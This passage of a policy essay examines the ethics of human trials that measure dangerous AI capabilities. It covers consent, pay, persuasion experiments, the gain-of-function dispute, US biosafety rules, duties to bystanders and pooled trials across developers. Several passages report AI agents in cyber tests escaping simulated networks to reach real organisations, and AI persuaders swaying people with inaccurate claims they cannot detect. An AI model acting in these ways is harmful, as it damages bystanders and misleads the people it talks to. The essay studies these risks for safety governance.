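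The board needs to see the actual task and the planned security measures, even when participants are not told everything, although one member with suitable expertise can read the most sensitive pages on the board's behalf. A confidentiality agreement also has to leave participants free to report an injury, seek medical help or complain about the organisers. They need to be able to do this outside the organisation running the trial, because that organisation may be the one treating them badly.

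Pay can affect whether consent remains voluntary. Active Site paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus if they completed the protocol, and told them they could leave and still be paid for the time they had spent. The study involved up to 156 hours of work in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and organisers understandably want people to stay. But a large enough bonus could keep someone in the study who would rather stop, especially near the end. Paying part of the bonus at intervals would weaken that pressure.

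Kelly and colleagues recommend telling participants that AI is involved and that their interactions are logged, checking that they have understood, and letting them agree to some uses of their data while refusing others. Permission for later research is particularly valuable because other teams can learn a lot from old transcripts and notebooks, as the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND showed. If organisers ask for this permission at the start, future volunteers may not have to repeat the same work.

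They also recommend offering the control group access to the AI system after a study, so that everyone shares the benefit. That is sensible for a trial of an AI tutor, but when a study asks participants to plan an attack, the control group should not get access to an unrestricted model afterward.

### Employees and contractors

Employees are convenient participants, but they may find it harder to refuse. The Belmont Report warns about pressure from people in authority, and the CIOMS guidelines mention subordinate laboratory staff among those who may fear retaliation if they decline. The Declaration of Helsinki says someone independent should seek consent when a potential participant depends on the researcher.

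Everyone in the Los Alamos trial worked for the laboratory, so its written consent and board review were especially important. An observer watched each participant throughout, partly for safety. Participants could find it uncomfortable to be watched by colleagues while failing at an unfamiliar task, and might worry that a manager would hear about it. An organisation can reduce the pressure on employees by having someone outside their chain of command recruit them, and by never telling managers who refused or how individuals performed.

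At Scale AI and SecureBio, testing was closer to ordinary paid work. Written tasks paid $28 an hour and programming tasks $50 an hour. Most people in the written-task group received hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, which the researchers cite as a reason to believe they did not cheat. These people could also admit to being stuck without risking a smaller payment. However, contractors who depend on the same company for their next assignment may feel unable to turn down a task, even if taking part is voluntary according to the form.

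A study is still research when employees do the tasks as part of their job. If a company publishes its staff's scores on tests taken with and without AI, the staff are subjects under the Common Rule's definition, provided the study meets the rule's other conditions. Because the company could have assigned the same questions as ordinary work, the staff's consent to the study should be separate from their employment contract, and anyone who refuses should get other work at the same pay.

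Graders and red-teamers might not count as research subjects, but an employer can voluntarily give them most of the protections that subjects get. It could give them the right to refuse particular material, limit how much they read in a week and provide access to counselling outside the company. These protections matter most for experts who work on one trial after another.

### When the participant is the target

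Participants in a biology trial play the attacker, whereas those in a persuasion trial play the victim and to some extent are victims, because the model is actually being used to try to change their minds.

The largest recent example is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, among them four world champions.

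In the first two experiments, AI shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did. The debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching in which they could study the AI that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

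These experiments did more than repeat earlier studies, which had mostly compared AI with online workers. They tested AI against skilled people with strong incentives and, in the last experiment, used real money. That experiment also shows how a persuasion trial can use something like a proxy task. The decision to give was real, but each person could lose at most a pound, which the researchers had provided.

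Limiting the risk to people's opinions is harder. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale but was still detectable, while the effect of the human persuaders was not. A lasting change of 1.9 points is small, and it is no injury if someone was convinced by a good argument. It is more troubling if the argument was false. Participants were largely unable to tell, since their sense of having been lied to had almost no correlation with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

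Given these results, a US team planning a similar trial cannot confidently assume that the effects of a 14-minute chat would soon disappear. This matters because the Common Rule exempts certain "benign behavioral interventions" from full board review if they are brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect. The chat is brief, but whether any lasting effect is adverse would depend on what the model had told people, which the researchers might not know until they had checked its claims.

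Consent is also awkward because warning people that their partner will try to change their mind might put them on guard and reduce the measured effect. The exemption allows researchers to mislead participants about the purpose of a study only if the participants have agreed in advance to be unaware of it or misled about it. The Belmont Report's conditions also support giving a general warning before the conversation and a full explanation afterwards. In a persuasion trial, that explanation should correct any important false claims, since participants are unlikely to have noticed them.

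Researchers might also prevent much of the harm at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI probably beat the coached debaters by supplying far more information. When they limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than them. If the number of claims matters more than whether they are true, a trial could instruct the model to use only claims it can support and might still measure most of its persuasive power. This would need testing, because the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number. A developer worried about deliberate manipulation would also want to know what a model could do without that instruction.

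Limiting a trial to obscure issues might also protect participants, since few people would mind having their view of an unfamiliar regulation changed. But it could exaggerate how much AI would outdo people in a debate that voters had followed closely, because AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

The persuaders were also research participants, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well each of them did. The canvassers came from a single fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The pay probably made them try hard, but a canvasser could be harmed if their employer saw their individual score, particularly since the study found that AI raised three times as much money. Researchers who recruit through an employer should keep individual scores from that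 employer.

Before repeating a persuasion trial on a new model, a developer could count how many checkable claims the model makes in conversations with simulated users. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen averages are too little evidence to justify replacing human trials, and earlier research found that shifting opinions and changing behaviour can be unrelated. But if a new model makes no more claims than the last one, the developer would have reason to question what they would learn from another few thousand conversations with real people.

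## Which rules cover danger to the wider public?

An ethics board protects the people who take part in a study. The worst harms from a dangerous-capability trial would mostly fall on people outside it, such as the owner of a computer that an agent breaks into, or the victims of someone who used the trial's findings to build a weapon. Under the Common Rule, a board is not supposed to consider harm from the use of a trial's findings. Biologists have argued about a similar gap for more than a decade, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who had no part in the experiment.

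### The bird flu experiments

In the early 2000s, the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, did gain-of-function research on the virus, making versions that spread more easily between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams wanted to find genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

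A US government advisory board asked researchers to delay publishing their experiments on a bird flu virus because the details might help someone make a biological weapon. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months. Then 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* to propose similar experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9, according to Klotz and Sylvester's *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014).

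Lipsitch and Galvani (2014, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*) argued that the Nuremberg Code counts against experiments with these pathogens. Under the Code, an experiment's risk must be in proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the same benefit must not be available by a safer method. They thought these rules for research on human subjects should apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the whole public.

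They also doubted the two benefits that defenders claimed, better surveillance of wild viruses and better vaccines. Most H5N1 sequences in one of the main public databases were already more than eight months old when they appeared there, so a warning would probably come too late. Mutations that helped one strain attach to human cells did not help more recent strains do so, which makes a list of dangerous mutations unreliable. Vaccine developers said that people had made many vaccines without knowing in molecular detail how the germ spreads.

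Lipsitch and Galvani preferred safer methods, such as studying single proteins, using viruses that cannot reproduce, or working with seasonal flu strains to which people already have some immunity. They conceded that a full understanding of how flu spreads would eventually require intact viruses.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took the argument further with an estimate of the death toll. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, gives their result as between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

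expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

For the first number, Lipsitch and Galvani had used a rate of two staff infections per 1,000 years of work in an American high-containment laboratory, or 0.2% a year. For the second, simple outbreak models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.01% and about 0.1%, the same range that Lipsitch and Inglesby reported. Their totals imply a pandemic that kills between 20 million and 1.4 billion people. The upper figure is close to the worst case, since even a virus that killed 60% of the people it infected would have to infect about 2.3 billion to reach it.

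These estimates are averages, and they come almost entirely from the small chance of a catastrophe. In nearly every laboratory-year, nobody outside the laboratory would die. The risk adds up, as it does with repeated AI trials. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection and a 1% to 11% chance that one spread widely.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* by describing the precautions in his laboratory. Staff worked in pairs when handling animals, kept all experiments inside closed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1. He also called for closer scrutiny of the assumptions behind the risk estimates. By his calculation, which *Gain-of-Function Research* cites, the accident his critics feared should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure amounts to one pandemic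 in 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that a record without accidents proves little. If no accident happens in n laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below two in 1,000 would take 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection. They added that staff had caught infections in high-containment laboratories in several countries, including Britain and China, and that laboratories usually under-report such infections.

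Both sides can cite the accident record. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, cite 639 American reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected staff, none of whom died or infected anyone else. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists outbreaks of the first SARS virus linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific later estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in this research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby had given about the same upper figure for a single laboratory.

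Fouchier was right that a national average may overstate the danger in a laboratory with unusually good precautions. But the evidence doesn't support a figure as small as his. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that his calculation missed something important, and that the true risk in that case is one pandemic in 10,000 years. The combined risk is one pandemic in 10 million years, which is 3,300 times his estimate.

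### What carries over to AI trials?

The death estimates do not apply to a wet-lab trial with harmless materials. A virus that cannot cause disease cannot start an epidemic, even if a beginner spills it repeatedly, so the second number in the calculation is practically zero. Lipsitch and Inglesby would probably have agreed, because they strongly supported research on dangerous organisms and thought almost all of it posed negligible or no risk of an epidemic. They objected only to creating new viruses that could cause a pandemic.

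The remaining danger to the public comes from someone who decides to misuse a skill, a finding or a stolen model. Laboratory accident rates can't be used to estimate that danger. Cyber tests are closer to the virus experiments, because an agent can leave a simulated network without anyone intending it. Evaluators can use their logs to estimate the chance of such an escape, as Anthropic's review of its test runs showed, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of the chance that one would spread widely.

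The demand for safer alternatives applies much better to AI evaluations. A proxy task can stand in for an uplift trial, just as a single protein can stand in for the whole virus in flu research, but both substitutes leave out part of what makes the real thing dangerous.

It also matters what a safer method must achieve. When Lipsitch and Galvani wrote, the US health department funded these flu experiments only if no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". They wanted a broader test of whether safer research could bring the same benefit to public health. Evans (2018) made a similar criticism of a later version of the rule in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, arguing that quite different experiments can serve the same values.

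The broader test is much stricter for an AI developer. A planning trial may be the only way to find out whether a new model helps beginners plan an attack. But if the purpose is to protect the public, the developer can often switch on its safeguards without running the trial. A trial would still be worthwhile where the safeguards are costly or a government needs evidence before it will act.

Lipsitch and Galvani also wanted an impartial risk assessment and a discussion not dominated by people with an interest in doing or funding the research. In AI, the developer often designs the trial, pays for it and judges whether it is safe to run.

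### American policy on dangerous biology

Governments call research "dual-use" when people could use it for good or harm. The United States had separate policies on such research, from 2012, 2014 and 2017, until the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged them in 2024. The merged policy's two categories were, broadly, risky experiments with listed germs and toxins, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Scientists seeking money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, would have to check whether their work fell into either category.

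The policy barely came into use. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH then announced that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

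The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work could cause serious harm to society and aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, helping it spread or bringing back an extinct one. If an outcome is only a realistic possibility, an agency can still fund the work after a single government-wide body of officials and experts has reviewed it.

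As of December 2026, this policy has replaced the 2024 one, but some of its deadlines have not yet passed. The review body was due by October 18. Agencies had until November 17 to send guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy gives them 180 days instead of 120. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the affected projects as paused.

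Scientists disagree about the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of these experiments, welcomes a ban that he reads as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Some infectious disease experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for an outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules find the wording too vague, including Marc Lipsitch, who told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

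### Would an uplift trial fall under the policy?

A wet-lab trial counts as life sciences research, since the policy's definition includes any study or use of living organisms. It is less obvious whether the trial uses a "biological agent", which the policy defines to include any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials. Read literally, that definition might include a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

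Even so, Active Site's trial would fall well outside the ban, because growing human cells and producing a glowing virus that causes no disease is not intended to bring about any of the seven outcomes. The trial also would not need the special review, because the policy excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

The policy counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society, so an alarming result about a chatbot might meet the second condition. It would still fail the first, because teaching a beginner does not change any organism.

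A planning trial is even further outside the policy, because no organism is involved. The policy does not ban purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that a group of officials will instead monitor how AI and biology develop together. So the policy applies least to trials in which people plan attacks with an unrestricted model, even though these seem the most worrying for the public.

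The policy would cover some conceivable trials. If evaluators asked trained biologists to use a chatbot to help make a real flu strain spread more easily, they would be doing the banned research, even if their aim was to study the chatbot. The policy also applies once someone proposes to build a dangerous virus that a computer model has designed.

A laboratory's obligations depend as much on who funds it as on what research it does. Los Alamos must comply because it is a government laboratory. A company that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its work in the field, including privately funded work. A developer with no such money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. Failing to may count against it when it seeks federal funding or contracts, which could matter to AI companies that sell to the government. The policy acknowledges that stopping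 privately funded research would take new legislation. The executive order separately called for a strategy on research without federal funding, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance.

### Biosafety committees

Biosafety committees review much more biology than any special review of dangerous research does. They check whether the organisms, equipment and containment in a laboratory are safe. Under the current rules, an institution with NIH support that works with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have one. At least two members must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community, whose residents are rarely represented on an AI company's safety team.

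The committees also work more openly than most AI evaluators. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post meeting minutes online. They must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures, and the public can request the reports. AI evaluators have no comparable duty to report a test that reaches an outsider's computer.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. According to NIH's table of the changes (2026), the new policy would cover natural germs that cause human disease as well as genetically modified cells and viruses, if the work poses a known or potential risk to human health. The comment period closed on October 19. The rules would remain a condition of NIH support, so they would still not bind a developer that pays for its own trial.

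Organisers of privately funded wet-lab trials should consult a biosafety committee anyway, as Active Site did, because the committee can catch a mistake in the choice of materials. But its members have no particular reason to ask what participants will know when they leave, or whether another laboratory has already run the same trial, and they would never see a trial that involves only planning.

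### The Menlo Report and cyber tests

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, addresses risks to people that ethics boards often miss in computer research. An experiment on a network can expose people's data or interrupt a service they depend on, but if the researcher never speaks to anyone, a board may conclude that the study has no human subjects.

The report adapts the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth. Respect for persons extends to people the research affects but does not target. Beneficence requires researchers to work out who might be harmed, reduce the risk and plan what to do if something goes wrong. Justice requires them to distribute the burdens fairly. The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, covers legal checks, openness about methods and results, and accountability for what happens.

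In a cyber test, these duties would call for the kind of checks and monitoring that evaluators added only after the 2026 incidents. Evaluators would also have to find the people affected, tell them promptly and help repair the damage.

The Menlo Report is guidance, so a private developer can ignore it. Laws against unauthorised computer access bind companies but are a poor substitute. The main US statute focuses largely on intentional access, so it is not well suited to an agent that uses a connection its operators thought was closed. A prosecution would also come too late to protect anyone from that test. Customers could do more by writing the report's duties into their contracts with evaluators.

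### What does an evaluator owe to bystanders?

In bioethics, a bystander is someone who is not enrolled in a study but may be harmed by it. Lipsitch and Galvani wrote in 2014 that scholars had paid limited attention to risks to bystanders. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson proposed an ethical framework for these risks in *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), drawing on the Belmont Report and the Nuremberg Code.

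Studies with volunteers can also endanger people outside the study. In 2017 a US ethics panel considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could agree to the risk for themselves, but they might pass the virus to a sexual partner, and it can severely damage a fetus. The panel advised against going ahead then, partly because of the danger to other people.

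Evaluators usually cannot ask every bystander for consent, because they cannot know in advance whose website an agent will attack, let alone who a future weapon might harm. Ordinary morality does not require it either, since people may drive cars without asking every pedestrian. But drivers must keep the risk low and have insurance. Their rules also come from a government that answers to pedestrians as well as drivers, whereas evaluators mostly set their own limits.

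The public may also benefit from a trial, since better safeguards protect the same people the trial puts at risk. This benefit can justify a small danger when the result is likely to improve those safeguards, but not when the trial is a needless repeat that offers bystanders nothing. The social value requirement should therefore be stricter for risks to bystanders than for risks to participants, who had the chance to refuse.

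Most of the existing frameworks leave that judgement to a developer that spends its own money:

| Framework | Whom it protects | Does it bind a private developer? | Does it consider repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Participants | Usually only with federal funding | Indirectly, through the importance of the expected knowledge |
| Nuremberg Code, as Lipsitch and Galvani apply it | Participants and the public | No | Yes, it rules out unnecessary experiments |
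| NIH biosafety rules | Laboratory staff and the surrounding community | Only if NIH supports the institution | No |
| US policy of July 2026 | The public, agriculture, the economy and the environment | Only with federal life sciences funding | Not expressly |
| Menlo Report | Anyone whom computer research affects | No | Indirectly, through the duty to reduce harm |

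## Can one trial serve several developers?

When each developer decides alone whether a trial is worth its risks, several may run almost the same trial on volunteers. A pooled trial tests several developers' models together, often with shared funding, and could replace some of those repeats. Active Site's laboratory trial was close to a pooled trial, so it shows fairly concretely what developers gain and lose by sharing.

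### What Active Site pooled

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the 77 people with AI could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them or run several at once. The Frontier Model Forum (the industry body), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Staff at six AI companies helped design and run it, including staff at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose models were not in the trial.

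The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. One laboratory, one ethics approval and one internet-only group served all three developers. Three separate trials of the same size would have needed 459 volunteers instead of 153. They would have cost $5.7 million at the same price per trial, though the second and third would probably have been cheaper because the team would already have worked out the tasks.

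Sharing one trial saved resources, but nobody can tell which developer's model helped. Active Site recorded how much each participant used each model, but participants chose which models to use. Someone whose cells were dying might well have tried a second chatbot, and a model that people turned to when their work was going badly would look worse than it was.

Putting every model in one group can also hide a dangerous one. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed at a task unaided, one of three chatbots raises this to 40%, and the other two make no difference. If equal numbers of participants settle on each chatbot, 20% of the AI group will succeed. A trial of Active Site's size would almost certainly detect a rise from 10% to 40%, but would detect a rise to 20% only about half the time. If the participants try all three chatbots and recognise the best one, the group's success rate will be close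 to 40%, but the organisers still won't know which developer needs to act.

A reassuring result can therefore serve several developers more easily than an alarming one. If beginners with three chatbots do no better than beginners without any, that is some evidence about all three, provided that people used each of them enough. If the result is alarming, each developer can blame the others. Active Site's trial gives less reassurance about some models than others, because participants had GPT-5 for only about the last twelve of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for about the last five.

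For a government, the combined group may be the right one to study. A would-be attacker can also open accounts with three companies, so the public faces the danger from all the chatbots together. A developer deciding whether its own model has crossed a threshold needs a result for that model alone.

Without separate results for each chatbot, attackers can't use the trial to pick one. Developers may also be more willing to take part if the result can't embarrass any one of them.

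### Telling the models apart

Organisers who want a result for each developer can randomly assign each participant either to one developer's models or to an internet-only control group shared by all the developers. With 77 people in each group, a shared trial for three developers would need 308 participants, compared with 462 for three separate trials, each with its own control group. For six developers, the figures would be 539 and 924.

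If developers share an internet-only control group and its members happen to be unusually good with their hands, every chatbot will look less helpful than it is. Recruiting extra people for that group makes this less likely, and is well worth the cost because every comparison depends on it.

Comparing the developers with one another takes even more people. On a task with a fairly high success rate, such as growing cells, detecting the difference between 60% and 80% success takes about 79 people per developer (with 80% power and a two-sided test, since neither developer is expected to do better). On Active Site's full sequence, detecting the difference between 6.6% and 12.4% would take about 400 per developer. Active Site found that it could detect differences better on individual tasks, where success rates were closer to 50%, so a trial that compares developers would have to rely mainly on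 those tasks, although they are less direct measures of whether someone can complete the whole sequence.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in his post for METR that most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward once organisers have recruited them. This holds for Active Site's design, where everyone in the AI group could use all the models. But testing another developer's model in a separate group requires recruiting and paying more volunteers and finding more bench space.

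Even so, separate groups within one trial would be much cheaper than separate trials. For illustration, if three-quarters of Active Site's $1.9 million was fixed cost, the rest comes to about $3,100 per participant. A trial with 308 people would then cost about $2.4 million, less than half the price of three independent trials.

Organisers could also learn something about each model without recruiting more participants. They could randomly assign each person one developer's chatbot for each task. For example, one participant might grow cells with Claude and assemble DNA with Gemini, while another does the reverse. The groups for each task would be small, and habits learned with one chatbot might carry over to the next. But random assignment would at least stop people from choosing a model because they were already struggling.

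### A trial every six months

A trial like Active Site's takes too long to fit into a product launch. Righetti estimates that companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, whereas a rigorous trial can take many weeks even after setup. He therefore proposes that developers share an in-depth trial, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, and that each developer keep using question sets to check its individual releases before launch.

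The trial would help developers judge how far to trust scores on the question sets. If models with higher scores also gave beginners more help in the laboratory, developers could put more trust in the scores until the next trial. If higher-scoring models didn't give more help, as seems to have happened in 2025, developers would know not to rely on the scores alone. One trial of several models gives only a few data points for this comparison, and a trial that puts all the models in one group gives just one, so this part of the proposal works much better with separate groups.

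Righetti considers funding a smaller obstacle than finding skilled staff. He suggests that AI companies could jointly fund the trials, or that government institutes could run them. But the trials need people to design and pilot laboratory tasks, recruit volunteers, train them to use the chatbots and read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the advice went wrong. A permanent team could improve at this with each trial, whereas six companies building their own teams from nothing would compete for the same few specialists.

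He also thinks question sets save less money than they seem to. Evaluators can rerun them cheaply, but much of their value came from showing that models did worse than experts, and models now pass most new sets within months. A set that cost $2.9 million and was useful for half a year is no cheaper than a trial.

Even with a trial every six months, a developer could wait more than a year for results. Active Site's participants worked from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. If later trials took as long, the developer of a model released just after one trial started would wait six months for the next one, two more for the laboratory work and another six for the paper. By then the model would be 14 months old, and the developer would probably have replaced it. The companies might hear the main result sooner. If the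 organisers told everyone within a month of the last session, the longest wait would fall to nine months, so a promise of quick reporting may help more than a third trial each year.

Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, for periods when governments need constant evidence. Organisers would keep recruiting people and observe how they performed as new models appeared. Medical researchers already run trials of this kind, called platform trials. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, doctors tested several Covid-19 treatments under one plan, adding some and dropping others as results came in. An AI version would also need to keep recruiting people for an internet-only group, because web search and general familiarity with biology change over time. Comparing this year's chatbot users with last year's internet-only group would credit the chatbot with any improvement in either.

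Righetti's proposal applies only where a developer can largely reverse a release, for example by tightening the safeguards. He excludes three situations: the developer can't withdraw the model, the possible harm before the next trial is too great, or the next trial is too far off. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in the first situation, so it would have to run its own trial before release or wait for the shared one. Active Site blocked all models except those from three companies it chose, and none of those models could be downloaded, so its result offers little direct help in deciding whether to publish weights.

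### Why developers still test alone

The law requires each developer to account for the models it releases, and a rival's trial of an older model will not meet that duty. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. The California law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

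But none of these laws requires a human trial, and they leave some room for shared evidence. In California, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. It could cite a pooled trial in that summary. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice acknowledge the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. They also have to gather information that doesn't come from testing their own model, such as published research and expert opinion, and a pooled trial would qualify.

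A pooled trial could not replace the rest of the EU assessment. The developer must still test the model it is about to release, and usually bring in outside evaluators, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one. At most, a developer could reasonably use the pooled trial to establish what beginners achieve with and without chatbots, then run its own tests to show how the new model compares with the models in the trial. This would still avoid repeating an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 participants.

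Release schedules also make it hard for developers to share a trial. To include an unreleased model, a company would have to either give outsiders access months before launch, when it is most worried about leaks, or delay the launch. Shared trials therefore suit models already on the market. Testing after release limits a trial's value as a warning, but it removes most objections based on commercial secrecy.

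Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves or tell one another. Publishing a finished trial should cause little difficulty. Exchanging launch dates or information about the abilities of unreleased models would be riskier. So would agreeing that nobody will release anything until the results are in, because that can look like an agreement to limit supply. An independent organiser can avoid much of this risk by dealing with each company separately and giving it only its own confidential results.

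Each company also has less reason to pay for a trial that the others will use. If Anthropic funds and publishes a good study of beginners, Google and OpenAI learn the same baseline without paying. Paskov and colleagues conclude that governments and philanthropists are well placed to support evaluations that no single organisation has an incentive to undertake. A trial costs around $2 million, which is little for companies that spend billions, so the stronger reason for public money is that it lets someone other than the companies choose the question.

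### What companies and governments already share

Several existing arrangements could support a pooled trial, but none regularly produces one. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. They exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't judge how much harm this has prevented. The agreement would be useful for warning rivals about a faulty test, as happened informally when Anthropic discovered its contractor's error. The Forum's grant to Active Site has given the public more to examine than the agreement has.

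Government institutes have gone further with joint testing. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. Each institute brought its own tests, which covered similar subjects with different methods. In each case two evaluators examined one developer's model, which is nearly the opposite of Active Site's design, but they used one grant of access and produced two partly independent opinions. Institutes from a wider group of countries have also run joint exercises, from which they mainly learned how to test models consistently.

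Britain's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to run a pooled trial. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It has £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure covers more than one year, so the two are not directly comparable, but the British institute is clearly better funded. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government gave it another £120 million in October 2026.

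Besides money and access, the institute would need to show that it could run a large human trial safely, because its agents reached real people and organisations during its own cyber tests in July. We also can't infer much from its quick report on Mythos about how fast it could run a trial in which beginners have to grow cells for weeks.

The new AI Biosecurity Lab seems less likely to fill this role soon than its name suggests. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The announcement does not mention tests of developers' models, but the lab's broader mission includes preventing threats that AI makes possible, so it could take up such tests later.

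The lab's £100 million of public money would pay for about 70 trials at Active Site's price. The rest, up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, consists of computing and model credits, model access and technical support. Credits would help in a trial, but they can't pay volunteers or rent a laboratory. If the lab began testing chatbots, two of the companies under test could be supplying up to two-thirds of its announced resources. The scientific advisory committee that the government plans for the lab would then need members with no ties to either company.

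In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an outside auditor but has no legal force. Embedded evaluators could see how a company elicits its model's abilities, and an auditor could check whether the company had acted on a shared result. Both arrangements cover each company separately, and neither compares one developer's model with another's. Embedding the same evaluators in several companies would allow such comparisons, but each company would have to trust evaluators who also knew its rivals' secrets.

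Sharing tasks may be easier to start than sharing a whole trial. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw "huge economies of scale" in libraries of standard tasks, to which several organisations would contribute so that none had to pay for the whole collection. One expert suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a trial starts, whether a task is a good proxy and what a given result would mean for the real world. Active Site did part of this when it gathered predictions of its own result.

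Developers could then run their own trials with common tasks, pass marks and control conditions. Their results would be much easier to combine than those of Anthropic and Los Alamos. Each developer would still have to recruit its own participants, so a task library would save design work but not greatly reduce the number of volunteers needed.

### What could go wrong with pooling

A mistake in a trial does more harm when several developers rely on it. If organisers choose a task that chatbots happen to be bad at, every developer receives the same false reassurance. Active Site's molecular cloning task might have had this effect if nobody had gone back to the transcripts. An error in the shared contractor's cyber test had already affected four companies.

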